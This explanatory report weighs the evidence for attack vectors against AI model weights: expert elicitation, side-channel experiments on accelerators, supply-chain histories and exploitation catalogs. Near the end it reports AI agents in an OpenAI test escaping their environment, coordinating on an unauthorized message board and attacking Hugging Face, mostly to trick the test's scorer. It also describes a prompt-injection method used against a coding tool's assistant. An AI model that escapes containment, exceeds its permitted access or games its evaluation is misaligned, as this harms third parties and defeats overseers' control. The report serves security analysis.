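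Experts also disagreed about what the strongest protection should look like. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every class of attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An average of these two positions would be hard to interpret.

RAND reports a consensus that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific vectors were or would become, although the experts were sharply divided over model extraction. It marks all five vectors as liable to change very rapidly. More interviews could help where experts confidently disagree, as they do about side channels, because some of them may know about operations that the others don't. Interviews probably won't help much with attacks on AI systems, because nearly everyone is unsure about them, so researchers need to try the attacks.

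### What elicitation adds, and how it can go wrong

Experts can describe weaknesses that never appear in an incident report. One told RAND that networks holding classified information, which should have no outside connection, had about 300 unintended communications a year. Others described "break glass" access, which lets someone in a legal or operations department reach all the encryption keys in an emergency. A security team can check who holds such access at its own company before a thief uses it.

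Insiders may also know about a method long before the public does. IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking many ciphers, by 1974, and the NSA already knew about it then. The method became public only in the late 1980s, so someone looking only for published evidence in 1980 would have found none.

But the same secrecy limits what an expert can tell an interviewer. An official may be able to confirm that states use a method but not which states use it, against what targets or how successfully. That could be enough to list a vector, but it is a poor basis for estimating whether an operation succeeds 30 or 70 percent of the time. Several experts may also rely on the same briefing, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. RAND does not say how it checked for this.

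The scoring process also had weaknesses. RAND first asked experts for estimates, then showed them tentative scores and invited corrections, and finally held workshops with them. Discussion can expose a bad argument or a misunderstood question, but people tend to stay near a number they have seen, and in a group they may defer to whoever seems best informed. RAND encouraged the experts to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This saved them time, but it left unclear whether an expert who said nothing about a vector agreed with its score or knew nothing about it.

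The published figures are rough, rounded averages. RAND calls them a "center of mass" because some experts gave only ranges or comments. If half the experts say 1 and the other half say 5, the average is 3, which none of them believes. In a small group, one expert can also move the average past the cutoff. If three experts score a vector 1 for OC3 and a fourth scores it 4, the average is 1.75, which rounds to 2, so one person has in effect created a requirement for SL3. That person might be the only one with relevant experience, or might be wrong. Publishing the range and number of respondents for each score would have let readers see such disagreements.

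RAND overruled experts when the evidence directly contradicted them, for example when someone called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out. This is reasonable, but it mostly corrects underestimates of what attackers can do. A single known case refutes the claim that an attack is infeasible, whereas almost nothing can refute the claim that a top state could manage it, because failed attempts rarely become public. RAND thinks its scores are more likely to be too low, partly because many state attacks stay secret, but these corrections would tend to raise them.

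The scores are probably most useful for ranking attackers and finding vectors that a security team has overlooked. They deserve more trust for phishing by criminals than for side-channel attacks by states. A company that plans to spend heavily because a vector scored 2 rather than 1 should ask its own experts first.

### The 2026 catalog of algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework from model weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems cheaper or better. Its catalog has 44 attack vectors and keeps RAND's five classes of attacker. It also has five security levels of its own, which add to the protection of the weights.

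Brass-Gershovich and colleagues again combined expert judgment with a literature search, and they added a gap analysis, which generally means comparing existing protections with those needed. Their appendix on how they elicited the judgments breaks down the participants by expertise and includes a workshop codebook, the list of themes the analysts used to sort what people said. The 2024 appendix on interviews has only an informal list of questions. With a codebook, readers should be able to see more easily how a discussion led to a finding, although they still can't check the participants' secret knowledge any more easily.

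The results differ sharply on human intelligence. In 2024, bribery and extortion scored 1 for both OC1 and OC2. Participants in the 2026 study rated human intelligence threats, and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs. Much of the difference is probably due to the target, since an employee can explain a training technique in a few sentences but can't convey terabytes of weights in conversation.

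The 2026 catalog also gives more weight to leaks that involve no conventional attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat employees who reveal too much in casual conversations or conference talks as a major risk. Requiring incident reports as evidence would work badly here, since the listener may do nothing illegal and the company may never learn of the leak. Expert judgment is therefore likely to matter more for insights than it did for weights, where most vectors had already been used in a real attack.

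Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley worked on both catalogs, and the later team deliberately adopted the earlier framework, so the two are not independent checks on each other. Where they agree, it may be because the first was right or because the later team kept the first catalog's assumptions.

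## Laboratory attacks on AI accelerators

RAND's experts disagreed about how dangerous side channels are, but researchers can measure whether a particular chip leaks information. In tests on several AI accelerators, they have recovered a model's architecture or some of its weights. They have also attacked server processors and recovered keys that protect confidential data. In the experiments described here, the researchers attacked hardware they controlled, and none tried to copy a frontier model.

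### How a chip reveals what it computes

The power a chip draws at any moment depends on the operation it is performing and the numbers involved. Changing currents also produce heat and radio emissions, and some operations take longer than others. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, of RAND, gives the example of RSA, a common encryption method. RSA raises one number to the power of another through a series of squarings and multiplications, which draw different amounts of power. Someone who records the power use can therefore work out the order of these operations, which reveals the secret key in a simple version of the calculation.

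Attackers need a different approach to recover model weights, because the chip performs much the same operation on all of them. The attacker guesses a weight's value and predicts how the chip's emissions would vary with different inputs if the guess were right. The guess whose predictions best match the measurements is probably correct. Each measurement is mostly noise because the chip does many other calculations at the same time, so the attacker may need thousands or millions of measurements. Architecture tends to be easier to recover, because a model's layers run one after another and different kinds of layer produce different patterns.

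*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) distinguishes physical attacks, which require access to the device, from remote attacks, which use only software. For example, a remote attacker might rent space on the same cloud server as the victim and watch for delays that the victim's work causes. Physical access gives more detailed measurements.

### Recovering weights

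In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues say they believe they were the first to recover a neural network's weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They attacked the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, small Nvidia computers that run AI outside data centers, in equipment such as cameras and drones. Both ran versions of EfficientNetB0, an image-recognition network. The researchers removed the heat sinks and placed a probe beside the circuits. They assumed that the attacker already knew the network's architecture. They report recovering 9,564 parameters (weights and related constants) from the Jetson Nano and 316 from the Orin Nano.

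The network has millions of parameters, so this was less than 1 percent of it. Collecting the measurements from the Jetson Nano took ten days, and the analysis took about six minutes per weight. At that pace, one computer would need more than 11 years for a million weights, although an attacker could divide the work among many computers. Horvath and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to extract the whole model but that a well-funded company or state would have them. They may be right, but they had not carried out the full attack, so their judgment is the same kind of evidence that RAND collected in its interviews.

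Several of the same researchers later attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialized circuits that large models rely on (Horvath, Shumailov et al., 2026, *Kraken*). They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer test network. *Kraken* gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of measurements needed, and contrasts this with the millions needed in BarraCUDA. However, the BarraCUDA paper reports an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same board, so the improvement there may be modest.

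In the other half of *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They could still detect traces of the weights from a meter away and through glass. They assumed they knew seven weights in a group of eight and searched for the last one among 5,106 candidates, using two million measurements. They tried this in three parts of the model, where the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They conclude that the leak exists but is not yet practical to exploit, and that metal shielding would stop it.

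### Recovering the architecture

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) measured emissions from the Edge TPU, a small Google accelerator whose internal design is secret. They had physical access to the board, removed its fan and heat sink, and could run their own models on it for comparison. They analyzed image-recognition networks such as ResNet-50 one layer at a time and identified each layer's type, size and other settings with 99.91 percent accuracy. They did not recover any weights.

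NC State, the researchers' university, wrote in its press release *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* that the technique "was able to recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy". The technique recovers only the architecture, so a thief would still have to train the model, which is the expensive part. Someone compiling a threat list from the press release could easily record the theft of a whole model.

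In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) measured a GPU's power use and temperature without a probe. They took the readings from Nvidia's monitoring software, which ordinary users can access, on an A40, a data-center GPU. From two minutes of readings, they could identify the families of eight public language models with 95 percent accuracy and of eight public image models with 91.25 percent accuracy. Average accuracy stayed above 89 percent when other programs were running. The language models had up to about three billion weights.

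They trained their classifier on recordings of the same models it later had to recognize. Kurian and colleagues point out that classifiers trained this way fail on configurations they have not seen, and a frontier model with a secret design would probably be one. Operators can also defend against the attack simply by turning off these readings, which Nvidia told Chaudhuri and colleagues they should do for sensitive uses.

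A thief might hope to learn a model's architecture with one method and its weights with another. None of these experiments carried out both steps on the same model:

| Experiment | Device | Access | Model | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano and Orin Nano (edge) | Probe on an opened device | Image network with millions of parameters | 9,564 and 316 parameters |
| *Kraken*, close range | Jetson Orin Nano (edge) | Probe on the chip | Two-layer test network | All 288 first-layer weights |
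| *Kraken*, at a distance | RTX 4090 (consumer) | Antenna up to a meter away | Language model with about a billion weights | A correct first guess for one of three weights |
| *TPUXtract* | Edge TPU (edge) | Probe on an opened device | Image networks such as ResNet-50 | Layer types and settings, 99.91% accuracy |
| *Energon* | A40 (data center) | Ordinary user's monitoring software | Public models, the largest with about three billion weights | Model family, 95% and 91.25% accuracy |

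### From the laboratory to a data center

Only one of these experiments used a data-center GPU, and it recovered no weights. The attacks that recovered whole layers of weights worked on small chips that the researchers could hold a probe against. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, in *Leaking at the Edge*, write that physical access to edge devices can enable attacks that are not feasible in a data center.

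*BarraCUDA* predicts that its method will extend to larger GPUs but require more effort. A GPU divides its work among units called streaming multiprocessors. The Jetson Nano has one and the Orin Nano has eight. On a large GPU running a very large network, an attacker might need several probes to cover all the units in use. Frontier models are also too big for a single GPU, so the attacker would have to measure many GPUs or settle for part of the model.

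Other work on the chip adds noise to an attacker's measurements. BarraCUDA reports that when the Orin Nano processed 16 inputs at once instead of one, the number of measurements needed per weight rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000. This is encouraging for an attacker, but the test covered one network on one small chip, whereas a data center may run many customers' requests together and its GPUs may switch between tasks.

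Not knowing the inputs may be a bigger obstacle than noise. To test a guess about a weight, the attacker has to know which numbers the chip multiplied by it, and some versions of the attack require choosing those numbers. An outsider would know only their own requests, not other customers'. *Kraken* (Horvath et al.) adds that attacks with chosen inputs don't work on language models, because the model first converts text into fixed lists of numbers, so the attacker can't set them freely. The attacker would instead have to target individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, which the paper leaves for future work.

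### How long a full copy would take

Even if these obstacles disappeared, the attacker would still have to extract an enormous amount of data. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. If a side channel leaks 1,000 bits per second, then one terabyte takes:

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{1{,}000\ \text{bits per second}} = 8 \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} \approx 250\ \text{years}$$

RAND assumed a rate eight times as high to get its figure of about 32 years. Both rates are assumptions, and neither was measured on a real accelerator. BarraCUDA's analysis recovered one 16-bit weight every six minutes, or about 0.04 bits per second, which is more than 20,000 times slower than the rate in the example. More computers would speed up the analysis, so this rate does not measure how fast the chip itself leaks.

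The calculation also assumes a single channel. An attacker who could record a thousand independent channels at the same rate would need about three months. But they would have to install and hide far more equipment, and would still have to overcome noise and unknown inputs. The example makes stealing a frontier model through one slow leak implausible, but it does not rule out a large operation against many chips.

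A thief may not need to extract every weight. Horvath and colleagues note in *Kraken* that many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, a method that changes only a small set of weights. The thief can download the public model and extract just the changes. This is a good point about adapted models, but the shortcut doesn't help much against a frontier model whose developer has published none of the weights. As the paper acknowledges, an attacker would then have to recover all of them.

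### Stealing a key instead

A stronger objection, and RAND's main reason for keeping side channels on its list, is that a thief who can copy the encrypted weights by ordinary means needs to extract only the key. At the rate in the example, a typical 256-bit key would leak in about a quarter of a second.

Confidential computing uses hardware to encrypt data, including the weights of a running model, so that even the machine's operating system cannot read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's version protects model weights in the processor, in the GPU and on the connections between them. Before the GPU releases the keys for a session, the hardware must produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software is running. The protection therefore also depends on keeping the signing key secret.

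Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted such a signing key from a recent Intel server processor. They controlled the machine's operating system and placed a device between the processor and its memory. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address the same way, so they could recognize repeated values without decrypting them, and from these they worked out the key. With it, they could pass Nvidia's attestation check while running AI software with no protection. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for a comparable setup.

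TEE.fail attacks the processor that works alongside the GPU, not the GPU itself, and the researchers recovered keys rather than weights. But if a company sends its weights to any machine that passes the attestation check, a thief could forge the attestation and receive them. The thief might not have to enter the company's data center, since the signing key could come from a server the thief had bought. A company can guard against this by accepting only processors that it knows are in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency operators are introducing such checks.

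Processor makers are unlikely to solve the problem soon. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because physical attacks are out of scope for the feature. Intel (2025) also continued to treat such attacks as out of scope. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic. The two companies exclude these attacks because of who they think should guard the machine, not because they doubt the evidence. An AI company that copied their list of threats would therefore omit an attack that researchers have shown to work, and would be assuming that someone else was guarding the server.

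### The public record

As of October 7, 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a real attacker using a side channel in a processor or AI accelerator to steal model weights or a key that protects them. BarraCUDA, Kraken and TEE.fail are all demonstrations by researchers.

Mohammadi and colleagues argue that model theft is more than a theoretical risk. Their example is the suspicion that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, copied OpenAI's models. They add that nobody has produced definitive evidence of theft. They also do not suggest that a side channel was involved, so the case is not evidence of attacks on accelerators even if the suspicion is correct.

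Spies have used side channels against older equipment. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) dates the exploitation of electromagnetic emissions to the Second World War, and in RAND's example, spies used microphones to listen in on an Egyptian cipher machine. Side channels as a broad class are therefore observed, but the theft of weights from an accelerator has been shown only as a proof of concept. A passive attack may also leave few traces for a victim to find and report.

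### What a proof of concept establishes

BarraCUDA recovered weights from a GPU, which, as far as its authors knew, no one had done before, although researchers had recovered architectures. This one success is enough to show that the attack is possible and to refute the general claim, reasonable until then, that a GPU's thousands of simultaneous calculations would hide the weights. But the experiment supports a claim only about the device and conditions tested, so a threat list should record these along with what the researchers recovered.

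Chuang and colleagues showed that $1,000 of equipment was enough, so a defender can no longer assume that only a rich attacker could afford the tools. The rest of the cost remains unknown. An attacker would also need specialists who can make the method work, and would have to get the device into a guarded building or find a way to use a key from a different machine.

It is also unclear how reliably the attack would work outside the laboratory. Chaudhuri and colleagues let their GPU cool to a fixed temperature before each recording, although they argue that a real attacker would not need to. The BarraCUDA researchers could measure an opened device for ten days without interruption. Horvath and colleagues warn in *Kraken* that removing the heat sink from a high-end graphics card to place a probe can make the card overheat and shut down. None of these experiments shows how often an attacker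 would succeed against a busy server whose operators were looking for intruders.

A demonstration also doesn't show that attackers would choose the method. Someone who can open a server and control its operating system can often just copy the weights, if they are there unencrypted. Even an attacker who needs a secret from the processor may have an easier route. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using only software, with no device attached to the memory. Side channels should become more attractive as companies encrypt their weights and close the simpler routes, so they matter most to a company that already has strong defenses. RAND's experts thought that even an amateur had a fair chance of exploiting less secure copies of the weights that a company leaves around.

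## Case histories of attacks described before they were seen

Researchers have recovered weights from small AI chips in the laboratory, but there is no public case of a thief doing so. Some other attacks were once at the same stage and later appeared in real intrusions. Software supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker reaches a target through software the target gets from others, has an unusually long record. Two researchers described one form of it in 1974, and the first known attack that closely resembled it was discovered in 2009.

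### The corrupted compiler

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the object code that a computer runs. In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), Karger and Schell, two US Air Force officers, considered how an intruder might hide a trap door, or secret entrance, in the Multics operating system. If the intruder changed only the object code, nobody reading the source would notice, but the trap door would disappear when the owners next compiled the system. They pointed out that an intruder could prevent this by corrupting the compiler so that it put the trap door back every time.

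Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made the compiler backdoor famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He had altered a Unix compiler so that it recognized the login program and added a second password to it. The compiler also recognized its own source code, so if someone used it to rebuild the compiler from a clean copy, it would insert both changes into the new one. Reading the source code of both programs would reveal nothing wrong.

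Thompson had taken the idea from an Air Force document, evidently Karger and Schell's report. His own version was a proof of concept, and it was publicly known. In *Trojan horses*, LeFebvre (1985) wrote to other programmers that November about "the famous 'trojan horse' of Unix".

Spies were already using a cruder kind of supply-chain compromise. RAND describes how the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read the messages of dozens of countries for decades. They bought it in 1970, before Karger and Schell wrote their report, but the full story became public only in 2020. A threat list compiled in 1984 could have called rigged equipment hypothetical even though governments were already buying it.

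### From Delphi to XZ Utils

Four later cases resemble Thompson's attack to different degrees. None includes a compiler that corrupts its own successor.

| Case | First known use | Public discovery | Resemblance to Thompson's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induc | By 2009 | August 2009 | Close: a programming tool infected the programs it built |
| XcodeGhost | 2015 | September 2015 | Fairly close: altered development software added code to apps |
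| SolarWinds | Break-in in September 2019; corrupted updates from March 2020 | December 2020 | Fairly close: malware changed the source only during compilation |
| XZ Utils | February 2024 | March 2024 | Partial: a trusted maintainer hid a backdoor in a release |

jpluimers (2016), in *Ken Thompson*, a programmer's blog post, gives a Delphi virus as a real instance of what Thompson described. Delphi is a programming tool, and the virus, Induc, looked for it on every computer it reached. It altered a library that Delphi built into each new program, so programmers unknowingly passed the virus on to their users. The infection spread through compiled programs while the programmers' own source stayed clean, as in Thompson's lecture. But Induc changed a library and left the compiler alone, and it did nothing except spread.

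XcodeGhost was an altered version of Xcode, Apple's software for making iPhone apps. Developers in China had downloaded it from a file-sharing service because downloading Xcode from Apple was slow. It added code to their apps that collected information about the user's phone, and some of the apps, including a version of WeChat, passed Apple's review and reached the App Store. Six months before XcodeGhost was discovered, The Intercept had published leaked documents in which researchers working with the CIA claimed to have made an altered Xcode of their own.

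The SolarWinds intruders put malware on the server that compiled Orion, the company's network-management software. When a compilation began, the malware swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to customers as a routine update. RAND lists Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon among the organizations affected. The corrupted updates went undetected for about nine months, until after the intruders had used the backdoor against FireEye, a security company.

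XZ Utils is a free data-compression package that many versions of Linux include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for about two years, became a maintainer and released a version with a backdoor. RAND writes that a maintainer unknowingly incorporated the backdoor, but the maintainer who released it appears to have been the attacker. The backdoor affected SSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, so its target was much like Thompson's. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins had slowed slightly and found the cause about five weeks after the release. There is no known case of anyone using the backdoor to break into a victim's computer, so planting it counts as an observed attack, while the break-in it was meant to allow remains hypothetical.

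Thompson's general warning was therefore correct. He suggested in the lecture that trusting the people who wrote a program may matter more than trusting a claim that the program is clean, and XZ Utils fits that remark better than it fits his compiler. There appears to be no known case of an attacker using a compiler that reinfects itself, as his did. His prediction would therefore count as fulfilled if a threat list recorded it as "supply-chain compromise", but not if it was recorded as "self-reproducing compiler backdoor".

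The broad label "supply-chain attack" can also include cases that nobody predicted. *Your ATs to Ts* (Hamer, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) groups SolarWinds and XZ Utils with Log4j, a widely used piece of software with a serious flaw. Its definition of a supply-chain attack covers vulnerabilities introduced by accident, which is reasonable for a company that has to repair them. But nobody planted the Log4j flaw, so it does not confirm Thompson's warning about deliberate sabotage.

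### The disputed server implants

Thompson also warned that tampering becomes harder to detect at lower levels of a computer, down to the microcode inside the hardware. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had tampered with hardware by placing tiny chips on circuit boards made for Supermicro, a US server company, and that the operation had affected almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. It attributed the account to 17 unnamed people.

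Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and Supermicro later said an outside investigator had found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

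This case does not qualify as "observed" under the definition used for the hotel locks. A real attacker may have done what Bloomberg described, but outsiders cannot find out which of the 17 people saw a chip and which had only heard about one. The companies' denials don't settle the matter either, because they had reasons to deny an embarrassing breach. A single board examined by two independent laboratories would be stronger evidence than another 17 interviews.

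RAND writes that Chinese attacks on computer hardware "allegedly provide access" to the servers of leading US companies, citing a 2019 Intercept article, and "alleged" is a fair label. RAND is less careful with badBIOS. It gives badBIOS as an example of malware that communicates with isolated computers, but doesn't indicate that the example is disputed. Dragos Ruiu, a security consultant, reported in 2013 that badBIOS was passing data between his machines by sound, and nobody has independently confirmed it.

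Other evidence makes hardware tampering plausible but does not support Bloomberg's story in particular. In 2019, the researcher Monta Elkins hid a chip inside a Cisco firewall using about $200 of equipment, which showed that an attacker would not need a factory. An NSA document published in 2014 describes staff intercepting shipments of network equipment and installing implants before sending them on, which is strong evidence that at least one government has tampered with hardware in transit. MITRE could not base an entry on this document because it was leaked. A compiler who accepted leaks could list the method without taking a position on Supermicro.

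### Leaks and imitation at AI developers

Neither of the two model leaks that RAND cites seems to have involved a break-in. Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a Mistral model also appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

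These cases fit the catalog poorly because most of its vectors involve an adversary trying to break in. In the Llama and Mistral leaks, the developers had given copies of the weights to outsiders, one of whom apparently passed them on. The closest entry is additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. RAND's examples for that entry include a stolen laptop with the records of 17.5 million US veterans and service members, but no model weights. The two leaks would have been more relevant examples. They suggest that a developer should worry about partners who hold its weights, but they provide very little evidence about whether a foreign intelligence service could get through its defenses.

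As of October 7, 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone breaking into a developer's systems and taking the full weights of a frontier model. In January 2026, however, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. The case confirms the risk from employees, but documents are much easier to carry off than terabytes of weights.

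Distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers, is better documented than it was when RAND wrote. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to US lawmakers the same month.

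A developer can see the questions that reach its model but not what the sender does with the answers. Anthropic therefore had good evidence of the traffic but weaker evidence that the answers were used for training. It also competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records. Even so, the claim came from a named company that gave specific figures and said whom it suspected, which is considerably more than Bloomberg gave its readers. Distillation should now count as observed, with a note that the evidence comes from the developers who say they were targeted.

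Distillation imitates some of a model's behavior without taking its weights, and the distilled model's owner still has to pay for training. RAND included distillation because its catalog also covers mimicry. A headline about "model theft" could refer to either the Llama leak or Anthropic's complaint, so a count that combined the two would be misleading.

### AI agents as attackers

In July 2026, an AI system carried out an intrusion that the victim, the developer and outside investigators all described. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Its *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) states that agents (models working independently with software tools) escaped the test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, which OpenAI had not intended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before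 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out.

METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, examined the agents' records and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

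The published accounts report no theft of model weights. OpenAI says the agents obtained credentials, private data and four private code repositories, among other things. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an account in which the customer content accessed was limited to five datasets and no other customer-facing models were affected. METR and Redwood cannot confirm this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the compromise from the investigation, so the evidence that the weights were safe comes from the companies involved.

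Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as matching the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting. The attacker's speed and independence fit the forecast well, but its origin fit less well. When Hugging Face published the disclosure on July 16, it did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an openly available model with no restrictions. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own test had caused the intrusion.

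An earlier sign of such attackers had also come in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign, although people still chose the targets. In its first statement on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI (2026) concluded that "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". That conclusion is fair for the models OpenAI tested, which ran with some of their usual safeguards switched off.

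Someone applying MITRE's rule would have to decide whether a test that went wrong counts as an attack by a real adversary. It probably should, because Hugging Face had not agreed to a test and had to respond as it would to any other intruder. RAND's framework sorts attackers into five classes by their staff, money and time, and none of these classes fits seven hundred agents with no budget and no human directing them.

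### Catalog entries that have gained a case

Of the six RAND vectors that had no direct example in 2024, three have gained one since.

Distillation is one attack that was described before it was seen. Another is the exploitation of existing vulnerabilities in machine-learning software. In the Hugging Face intrusion, AI agents got in through flaws in the software that processes datasets. Human attackers have also exploited such vulnerabilities. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

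The third is prompt-triggered code execution, in which an attacker words a message so that an AI system runs harmful commands. In February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan warned that an outsider could do this to an AI assistant that sorted bug reports for Cline, a coding tool, and could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions. About a week later, an intruder published an unauthorized version of Cline, apparently using the method Khan had described. This gap was much shorter than the 25 years between Thompson's warning and the first close match. Because Khan had described a specific flaw in a specific product, his warning may have helped the intruder as well as the defenders.

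Penetration of physical hardware security probably never belonged among the six. RAND's definition includes smartcards, and pirates were breaking the smartcards in pay-television boxes in the 1990s, but RAND's examples did not include these attacks. An entry can therefore look hypothetical because its compiler missed an old case, though the smartcard attacks do not show that anyone has broken the secure hardware around an AI model.

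There appears to be no new case of model extraction or organizationally approved access. For weight theft, the lack of a model extraction case matters more, because model extraction is the only one of the six that recovers a model's actual weights through ordinary queries.

### The predictions nobody collects

These histories start from attacks that happened and look back for someone who predicted them, so they don't show that every demonstrated attack is an early warning. Thompson's lecture is famous partly because people keep citing it in connection with SolarWinds and similar cases. Hamer and colleagues could draw on 106 threat reports about three supply-chain incidents, but an attack that nobody tried leaves no incident reports.

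Case histories alone cannot show how often a demonstrated attack is later used, because they leave out the demonstrations that led to nothing. If researchers demonstrated 100 attacks and criminals later used five, someone collecting case histories would find five correct predictions and might conclude that researchers are usually right, despite the other 95. The same five cases would exist if researchers had demonstrated only ten attacks. Measuring the rate requires starting with all the demonstrations and following each one, which is closer to what studies of exploitation rates do with known software flaws.

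RAND's entry on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet, includes attacks that have been described but may never have been used. Researchers have shown that malware can send data out of such a network through a computer's internal speaker, a disk cable or its memory circuits. RAND cites no attacker who used any of the three. It does cite a study by the security company ESET, which found 17 sets of malware that had attacked air-gapped networks over 15 years, all using USB devices. Attackers may have used the other methods without anyone noticing, but the public record suggests that defenders would have been right to prepare for USB drives first.

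It is also hard to decide when a prediction has failed. The first well-known attack of the kind Thompson described in his 1984 lecture, Induc, came to light in 2009, 25 years later. Someone reviewing the lecture in 2008 might reasonably have judged it a failed prediction, like the disk cables.

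## Counts of how often known weaknesses are exploited

Measuring how often attackers exploit known weaknesses requires a list that also includes the weaknesses they ignored. Software security has such a list, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). When someone finds a flaw in a product, an authorized body can give it a CVE number and publish a short record of it. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* put the number of published CVEs at more than 318,000 in May 2026.

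Attackers are known to have exploited only a small share of published flaws. This is the best statistical argument for listing only observed attacks, because a defender who treated every published flaw as equally urgent would spend nearly all their time on flaws that nobody uses.

### The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog

Since November 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for adding a flaw:

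- It has a CVE number.
- There is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it.
- Defenders have a clear action to take, such as installing the vendor's update.

CISA counts an attempted attack as exploitation, even if the attacker's code fails because the target isn't vulnerable or runs on a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to attract attacks. Scanning for a flaw doesn't count, and neither does a proof of concept. In October 2026, CISA listed two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*, the security company CrowdStrike had reported three days earlier that it had seen tests, probes and failed attempts but no successful attack. CISA may have had other evidence, but the failed attempts would have been enough.

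The third condition keeps out some flaws that attackers have certainly used, so a flaw's absence from the catalog is not evidence that nobody has exploited it. In early October 2026, an intruder combined three flaws to break into a fully updated Ivanti device, which gives employees remote access to a network. One of the three had no fix yet, and SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list* reports that it was not in the catalog. The condition makes sense for CISA because US federal agencies have to act on the catalog's entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* describes a June 2026 directive that gives them three days to act on the most dangerous flaws.

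Outsiders can't always check the entries either. According to SC Media's *CISA details known exploited vulnerabilities considerations*, CISA draws on researchers, vendors, partners and paid intelligence services. SecurityWeek found no public report of exploitation for some entries, although CISA confirmed that attackers had used every one. Those entries resemble the "reported, non-public" grade in MITRE's older method. CISA sometimes removes entries. According to Cyble, in 2025 it removed a flaw in Velociraptor, a tool for investigating intrusions, because it found the evidence of exploitation insufficient.

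### Half a percent, or six

In May 2026, the KEV catalog had 1,590 entries, according to the online tally *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). That was 0.5 percent of the 318,000 published flaws. 0dayNews' *KEV catalog comparison* shows that the catalog had grown to 1,807 entries by November 30, but the number of published flaws had also grown quickly.

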